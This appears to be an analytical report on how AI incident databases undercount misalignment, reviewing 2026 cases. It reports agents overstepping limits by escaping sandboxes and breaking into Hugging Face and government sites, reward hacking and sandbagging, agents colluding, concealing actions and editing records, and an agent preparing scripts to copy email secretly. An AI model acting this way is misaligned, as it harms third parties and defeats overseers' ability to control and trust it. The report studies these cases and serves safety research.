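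Serious misuse can be just as hard to detect. A spy, unlike a fraudster, hopes the victim never finds out. The 2025 espionage campaign became known because Anthropic was monitoring its own product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and Mengesha and colleagues add that attackers do not disclose their activities and that failed attacks go unreported. So the databases probably overstate fraud relative to misalignment, but it is much less clear that they overstate the kinds of misuse that could lead to catastrophe.

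Harms from structural causes are often not events. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English. It penalises residents of certain postcodes for years until the lender replaces it, and no one identifies the pattern. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that they do accept some reports of harm to society as a whole, such as one that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, and the editors find such cases the hardest to compare with others.

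The people who submit reports also shape the record. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them sent in articles they had come across. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspected that the number partly reflected the interests of a small group of editors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

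### A worked example

Suppose that in some year people commit 1,000 frauds with AI and AI systems commit 100 misaligned acts, and that a database records 20% of the frauds but only 1% of the misaligned acts.

| | Frauds | Misaligned acts | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 1% | |
| What the database records | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The database makes misalignment look about 18 times less common than it is. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct this, because with ten times as many events of each kind, misalignment's recorded share would still be about 0.5%.

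The table's figure of one misaligned act is an average. If each of the 100 acts has an independent 1% chance of detection, there is a 37% chance that the database records none of them. A record with almost no misaligned acts, like the one up to 2025, is therefore weak evidence that such acts were rare, and it is not evidence that they were common. If only 20 acts occurred in the year, there would still be an 18% chance of recording at least one.

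If developers and journalists looked harder and caught 10% of misaligned acts instead of 1%, the database would record ten times as many, even if the systems behaved no differently. This could explain some of the growth in reports about agents in 2026, though nobody knows how much.

The detection rates in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Dividing the recorded counts by guessed detection rates gives an answer that depends mostly on the guesses. The example only shows how large the error could be even if nobody misreports a case.

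### Novelty and alarm

Other biases make misalignment look more common than it is. Richards and colleagues note that the media favour incidents that are surprising or controversial, and an AI system that appears to defy its makers is both. *Scheming in the wild* acknowledges that its cases are biased towards behaviour dramatic enough for someone to post about it. Collections may also count a dramatic story more than once. The OECD's monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so it can record a follow-up article written weeks later as a separate incident.

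Alarm can also make misuse look more common than it is. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that claimed deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

Researchers add to the record by deliberately looking for failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents. Of these, 285 were research demonstrations or security flaws that researchers or companies had disclosed, and only 5 of the 285 had caused actual harm. The share of cases with actual harm also depends heavily on who publishes. Among cases where a generative AI system itself had acted, the share was 24%, but it rose to 31% without the website that supplied the most records and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

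The counts also depend on which incidents are collected. Kumar and colleagues excluded deepfakes and found nearly as many cases of actual harm from failures without an attacker (87) as from attacks outside the laboratory (92). The large lead of misuse in the general databases therefore depends partly on counting deepfakes. The 87 cases combine malfunction and misalignment, so they cannot show which of the two is more common.

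False alarms could also hide the gap in detection. If the worked example also included 1,000 ordinary agent failures, and journalists described 2% of them as deliberate, the database would hold 21 apparent misaligned acts and 200 frauds, close to the true ratio of 1 to 10. But 20 of the 21 would be ordinary failures, and anyone who studied them to learn how misaligned systems behave would be misled.

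The more severe a harm is, the less likely it should be to go unrecorded or be attributed to the wrong cause. An act that kills many people will not go unnoticed, and investigators will spend longer looking for its cause. This is a reason to trust the record of the worst cases more than the totals.

### What reporting laws would change

Lawmakers have started to require developers to report some incidents, which could reduce the dependence on journalists. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", including deaths, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems, the *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* survey lists deadlines of 2 days for such disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December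 2027 and August 2028, so many of these reports are probably more than a year away.

The European rules mainly cover harm that has already happened. They would add cases the press misses, but leave out a misaligned act that somebody stopped in time. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, with no mandate to combine or publish them. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

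California's SB 53 comes closer to filling this gap. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition. Neither law requires the reports to be public.

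These laws could therefore give officials a better record of misalignment than the public has, but they would do little to fill the other gaps. Incident reports do not include the number of uses, so officials would still lack anything like California's mileage figures for self-driving cars. No single company could report structural harm. The laws also depend on the developer noticing the act. In one study cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

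Evidence can also be lost when an act is reported late. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. If an investigator heard about an act 170 days later, the mean delay for autonomous vehicles, logs kept for the default period would be gone. The developer would probably have saved them if it had suspected deception, but would have had no reason to if it had taken the act for a bug.

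## Misaligned behaviour observed in AI agents

Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran a contest called the Misalignment Bounty to collect clear examples of AI agents acting against people's intentions. It ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025 and received 295 submissions, nine of which won prizes. Developers also occasionally noticed cases themselves. In December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

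By November 2026, many more cases had been reported. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) counted over two dozen in the "misalignment reports" that OpenAI had begun publishing in September. Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government laboratory had disclosed others, and users had posted hundreds online.

### Cases that users posted online

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has collected the most cases reported by users. For *Scheming in the wild*, its researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned an AI system alongside words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm. They kept only posts with an image or a link to a chat, so they could read what the system had written. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and returned 3,391,950 posts.

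A cheap language model then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, under instructions to keep any it was unsure about, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each of these with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an ordinary error had to be a less plausible explanation. About 1 in 200 posts (895) scored 5 or more. Merging those that described the same event left 698 incidents.

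The researchers call the incidents "scheming-related", a broader term than scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer or user did not intend, but an incident could qualify if the agent was only disobedient or only secretive. Most cases barely qualified: 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

In the case that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. The library's maintainer rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. Lower-scoring cases were more mundane. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored several orders to stop. Another lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting.

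To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined rating at 0.77. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because averaging two people's ratings cancels out some of their individual errors, which makes the average easier to agree with than either person's ratings. The researchers had also picked Opus 4.6 because it did best of nine models on these same posts.

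As with the MIT tracker's severity ratings, a small error rate could distort the result. If the model accepted 1 in 500 of the posts it should have rejected, about 365 of the 895 cases, or two fifths, would be false. A check on 52 posts could not detect such a rare error. The researchers told the model to assume an ordinary mistake when in doubt, which should reduce the number of false cases.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so an increase in complaints about AI does not fully explain the rise in incidents. Greater use of agents could still explain it, since companies released several new agent products during those months. The researchers had no usage figures and could not separate this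 explanation from more capable models, new reporting habits or a change in the models' propensities.

The sample is also self-selected, and X has many technology professionals, who mostly use agents to write software. The true number of cases is almost certainly higher, because most are never posted on X.

The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year by late August.

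The near-doubling of cases in a month that newspapers reported followed a quiet June. The Hindustan Times gives the observatory's daily rates as 10.5 incidents at the earlier peak in March and 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August. June's total works out at about 5 a day, so the rate halved after March and then rose slightly above its old peak. Changes in usage and publicity probably explain some of these swings. News of the attack on Hugging Face broke in mid-July and may have prompted users to post.

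According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), most of these incidents caused no significant harm, although a growing share showed more severe signs of deception. In one case from The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place in a morning class. The user had not asked for this and did not know about it. Other agents imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act.

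### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers can read their own systems' logs, so they can say much more about causes than a user with a screenshot. The most detailed account so far is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. Around 700 agents formed an informal "collective", according to The News International. They obtained some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system, and copied private test material into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI linked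 the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed:

- The agents tried to cheat on their tasks to get a higher score, which researchers call reward hacking.
- They rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.
- Agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages.
- They adopted goals from one another.

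The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. Most agents had already got the correct answer to their task by cheating, but they believed that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI also found a cause in the main model's training. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. The same behaviour had also led to cheating on other kinds of task. One agent that was meant to recreate a software package instead obtained the original and copied it.

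People at OpenAI had missed warnings too. In late May, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. Staff rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

According to The Indian Express, a published review by outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that some agents had tried to interfere with the scoring and others had explored ways to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI's technical report also described attempts at concealment, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

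### Other cases at OpenAI

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and private files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the Australian authorities found that it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

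On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites. It had not made the episode public before researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. OpenAI then promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

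Later that month, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations whose websites its agents had accessed or used improperly. They included the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Census Bureau and Department of Education. The agents had been looking for public information, and OpenAI said the government data they reached was public. But some agents had tried to get past the sites' protections, and some had republished the Commission's data on another website.

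Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* also reports at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepted that this use was inappropriate. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, the number of organisations notified later passed 100, and OpenAI expected its review of the records to take months.

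In another case, on 20 September, an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes and a reviewer began looking at it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

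On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case from a training run on 17 October. According to Cornelißen, an agent had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, it replaced its record of the work with a summary, as agents routinely do on long tasks. The summary was accurate, but the agent then began preparing scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address. In its reasoning, it called the recipient an "attacker". It checked its original instructions and saw that they had nothing to do with email, but dismissed the discrepancy as a quirk of the test environment. The scripts never ran and no email was sent.

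OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run. It suspects the cause is training data meant to teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. It removed one such dataset, but that dataset cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained without it had behaved similarly.

### Cases from other laboratories

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, all of them in security tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. The Hindustan Times describes them:

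- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model compromised accounts unrelated to its task before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

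CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, summarised three of the cases as unauthorised access to several organisations' production systems. The public descriptions are similar, but the causes differed. Anthropic's staff made the mistake with the internet connection. In the Opus 4.7 case, the agent may also have mistaken the business for its target.

On 9 October, Anthropic described further unintended actions by its models. In one case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In another, a model worked around restrictions to reach data it was not supposed to have. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the company said several of the cases had occurred in regular use rather than in tests, and that the impact was minimal.

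According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta disclosed in August that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Google has disclosed similar incidents, in which its Gemini model hacked other companies, according to Digital Trends.

AISI reported on 4 August on a security test it had run with seven models. It had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

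In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a real software project, created fake identities and pressed one of them to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed for the test, and it acknowledged that some of its prompts were misconfigured.

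The AISI test is unusual because it measured how often agents misbehaved. They exceeded the test's scope in about 8% of runs. But the agents were doing a hacking task without their usual safeguards, so this figure doesn't show how often products on sale misbehave.

The true number of cases at the laboratories could be much larger. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents". Digital Trends notes that some of these were ordinary internal tests. Without a published list or definition of the incidents, it is unclear whether they include thousands of real intrusions or are mostly cases in which agents were blocked from gaining access and gave up.

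### Classifying the Hugging Face case

OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face misalignment, but it also fits other descriptions, including organisational failure, in which the people running a system neglect precautions that would have prevented the harm. The UN panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which would be an organisational failure.

| Source | What it requires | The Hugging Face case |
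|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person intends the harm | No. OpenAI wanted attacks on test software, and nobody wanted an attack on Hugging Face. |
| Malfunction | The system errs without knowing that its action is harmful or unwanted | Partly. The agents were wrong about how the test was scored, but some wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised. |
| Misalignment, broad sense | The reason for the act lies in the system or its training | Yes. OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar behaviour. |
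| Misalignment, narrow sense | The system represents what its developer wants and acts against it anyway | Yes for agents that noted the problem and took part anyway. Unclear for the rest. |
| Organisational failure | People neglected precautions that would have prevented the harm | Yes. Staff had seen warning signs in May, and the tests resumed in July. |

The case could therefore count as an example of at least three of these sources. The attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had followed up the warnings from May, or if its agents had stopped at the limits they recognised.

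Judging whether the agents were misaligned in the narrow sense depends on their written reasoning. One agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and arguably unauthorised, then wrote "Yet goal solution". Another wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, and a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Written reasoning is some of the best evidence available about what an agent knew, but it isn't conclusive, because it does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour, as *Scheming in the wild* warns.

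The case from 18 November is harder to classify as misalignment in the narrow sense. The Hugging Face agents used forbidden means to pursue a goal that people had set, whereas the agent with the fitness document pursued a goal that nobody had set. That agent seems to have been confused about its task, so its behaviour may be less alarming than it sounds. It saw the evidence that it was wrong and explained it away. It is reasonable to call this a malfunction, and also reasonable to call it misalignment in the broad sense because OpenAI suspects that the cause lies in training.

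Other organisations' labels vary as much. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for some of its September cases and "agent spam" for others, such as agents posting information online without being asked. The OECD's incident monitor attaches AI-generated explanations to the news articles it collects. Its entry on the Centre's study, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, lists 15 articles. The explanations attribute the same behaviour to the "use" of AI systems, to "malfunction", to "misuse or malfunction" and to deliberate disobedience. They classify the harm described in the study as actual for 14 articles and as only potential for the other.

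The monitor grouped all of these articles into one entry, though the study covers nearly 700 incidents. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is also a single entry, covering the 306 incidents of July. Misalignment would therefore look rare in a count of entries but common in a count of incidents.

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a definition of a "control incident". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the term means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or an adversary directing it. The Hugging Face case meets this definition. The definition should make incidents easier to count, since investigators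 do not have to establish what the agent knew. But it puts an agent that mistook a real company for a fictional one in the same category as an agent that knew the difference, and these cases may have different implications for the risk of catastrophe.

### Trying too hard, or misaligned?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. AI systems have long found shortcuts that meet a goal as literally stated but not its purpose. In these incidents, developers built agents to find security flaws and put them in flawed or permissive environments. Mitchell thinks people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm are the more immediate danger, so on her reading even these incidents are a reason to worry about misuse.

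Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, emphasises that the agents repeatedly chose methods their operators had not authorised. Similar behaviour has appeared in systems from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. He thinks this suggests the problem is hard to fix and not a quirk of one company's training. He also says the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

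Much of the evidence fits Mitchell's description. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, and many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards. The accounts contain no evidence that the agents had a long-term goal of their own, which is the form of misalignment that worries Shah and colleagues most.

If misalignment means knowingly acting in ways the developer did not intend, an agent can be misaligned while pursuing a goal it was assigned. Suppose a company hires a security tester to attack its own network, and he breaks into a different company because he thinks it has useful information. He is trying to do his job, and his employer should have supervised him, but he knows he has no permission to attack the other company.

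Mitchell's explanation also doesn't fully account for the causes. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking up spending on medicines, and the agents that tried to get past protections on American government websites were looking for public information. No one had asked them to hack anything. In AISI's test, some agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Some of the Hugging Face agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task.

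Better test design and supervision would probably have prevented many of these incidents, as Mitchell argues, but they probably would not remove the underlying behaviour, as Hobbhahn argues. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the cases as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents escaped, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring the agents properly in any of these cases.

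If agents misbehave mainly when people give them impossible tasks and no supervision, the risk of catastrophe depends on how careless their operators are. But if agents ignore limits whenever doing so is useful, the risk grows with their abilities and access, even when operators are careful. The incidents so far partly support both accounts. A system with more to hide might not have left such evidence, a possibility that theories of concealment address.

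### How severe the cases were

None of these incidents approached a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. According to the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 1 is for signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production systems.

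The Centre's study describes the most expensive individual cases. A coding agent deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work. Another, deployed inside Amazon's cloud business, decided to delete and rebuild an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A third, which controlled a cryptocurrency fund, sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had manipulated it. The most serious allegation, made in a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, is that a chatbot encouraged a man's paranoid beliefs.

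The researchers could not establish that any of these harms came from scheming. An agent can also delete a company's data by misreading an instruction or failing to foresee what a command will do. Cases with strong evidence of misalignment generally caused little or no harm. The fake identities in AISI's test did not fool the maintainer, the email scripts never ran, and Anthropic described the impact of its October cases as minimal. The first two would usually be classed as near misses. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to combining strong evidence of misalignment with real harm, but the known damage was mostly stolen data and credentials, and the cost of cleaning up.

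These harms were small partly because most agents still work with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. The Centre's researchers point out that the same behaviour would do far more damage in an agent with access to a power grid or a financial system. Whether agents cause much larger harms may therefore depend as much on what they can access as on any change in how they behave.

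The claim that clear harms from misalignment, in the narrow sense, are scarce was accurate until late 2025. Several developers and a government laboratory have since documented agents exceeding limits, in some cases knowingly, and the Hugging Face attack had a real victim, so the claim no longer holds for minor harms. It still holds for serious harm, because no published case shows that an AI system killed anyone, or did lasting damage on a large scale, by knowingly acting against its developer's intentions.

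## Controlled tests of what systems can do and would do

A kind of harm may be missing from the record because no AI system would cause it, or because no system yet could. Incident counts cannot distinguish these explanations, but controlled tests partly can, because researchers can put a system in a situation that has not yet arisen in the world and observe what it does.

### Why a missing ability leaves no trace

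A catastrophe that someone or something brings about through AI needs four conditions to hold at once.

| Condition | Attack with an engineered pathogen | Takeover by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can help a person make and spread a pathogen who otherwise could not | The system can escape oversight and gain lasting control |
| Willingness | A person wants mass death | The system has a propensity to try |
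| Opportunity | The person has a laboratory, materials and access to the system | The system has access to networks, money or its own training |
| Failure of safeguards | Filters, monitoring and suppliers' checks all miss the plan | Monitors, access limits and staff all fail to stop the system |

The expected number of such harms is a product:

expected harms = uses × capability × willingness × opportunity × failure of safeguards

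Each term after "uses" is the probability that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. Suppose 100 million people use a system, 1 in 100,000 of them wants to cause a pandemic, 1 in 100 of those has a laboratory, and safeguards fail a tenth of the time. If the system can give the necessary help, capability is 1 and the expected number of attacks is 1. If would-be attackers are 100 times as common, the expected number is 100. But if the system cannot give the help, capability is 0 and so is the expected number of attacks, however many people want one.

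While AI systems can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic attack, the record will contain no such attacks whether there are a thousand would-be attackers or a hundred thousand. Someone who thought those two numbers equally likely should still think so after seeing the empty record. The record also can't distinguish a system that would seize power at the first chance from one that never would, as long as neither is able to.

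This is a reason to set an empty record aside, but not to expect a catastrophe, because the record is equally poor evidence that would-be attackers are numerous. Capability is also seldom exactly zero, and once systems can help a little, the record begins to provide a little information about the other three conditions. That information can go out of date as capability grows, because people give more access to more capable systems, which may also be better at defeating safeguards.

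### Tests of help for an attacker

Tests of misuse mostly measure capability, because researchers can't run an experiment on how many people want to kill millions. In biology, they usually measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with an AI system than without one.

The largest such test in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block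 dangerous requests switched off.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), against five without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. An analysis they had not planned in advance pooled the five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants with models did get further, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

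The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do. Five people managed the core tasks without AI. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and somewhat simplified tasks, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show that a participant could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

Computer-based tests give a more worrying picture. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's researchers, in reflections published by METR (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares that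 study with others of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts found no significant uplift, and a later one found a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4. The studies' designs differ too much for these figures to show a clear trend.

Part of the gap between on-screen tests and laboratory results comes from the people using the models. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices using models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices had somewhat older models, but they probably also failed to get the best results from them. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

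Another part comes from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set and then join them. The original count suggested that poor lab technique was the problem, because 56 people in the language-model group were recorded as having requested the right pieces and only 12 finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

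The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since those who planned well were probably better at laboratory work too. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer systems. Choosing the pieces is a computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. These models also handle badly written questions better. If bad advice caused much of the failure, better models could raise the success rate without any improvement in novices' laboratory skills.

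Only a new laboratory trial could settle this. The AI company Reflection has begun such trials, but in the study in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices only wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. They used either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. The study was small, one participant was a large outlier, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the study was too small to establish that.

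Automation may also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that combine biology with software. In one demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. An attacker would still need the robot, so in the four-part model automation shifts some of the difficulty from capability to opportunity.

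Researchers can test cyberattacks more realistically, because a simulated network can closely resemble a real one. In April 2026, an AI model became the first to complete a simulated network attack that AISI had built. Newer models are better at finding the flaws that such attacks exploit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. The model may have seen some of them in training, but that cannot explain its results on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding vulnerabilities there.

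Limited capability therefore explains the lack of catastrophes in the record less well for cyberattacks than for pathogens. Agents have already carried out real break-ins, for the spies that Anthropic caught in 2025 and, in 2026, without being asked. Nobody has yet used one to cause mass harm, which is some evidence about attackers' motives, their access and the defences they face. For an AI-assisted pandemic, it is still unclear how much of the period covered by the record should count as evidence.

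### Tests of whether a system could scheme

Google DeepMind used the same argument in a safety case it published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned system needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. A system lacking either could not cause such harm, whatever its aims. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model had no bad aims, which would have been harder.

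Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case, which argues that its model is unable to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The tests also covered particular tasks, whereas the safety case depends on the model having no dangerous ability anywhere.

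The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one change to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary checks caused the harm, without anyone hiding anything.

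These cases are strong evidence against any claim that an unstealthy system is harmless, and they show why the capability argument does little to excuse the record of malfunctions. They are weaker evidence about takeover. Barrett and colleagues count a loss above $1 billion as severe, and Knight Capital's was smaller. Neither event came near a catastrophe, partly because people saw the fault at once and worked to fix it. A system trying to keep control would have to survive that response, and stealth would probably help it a great deal.

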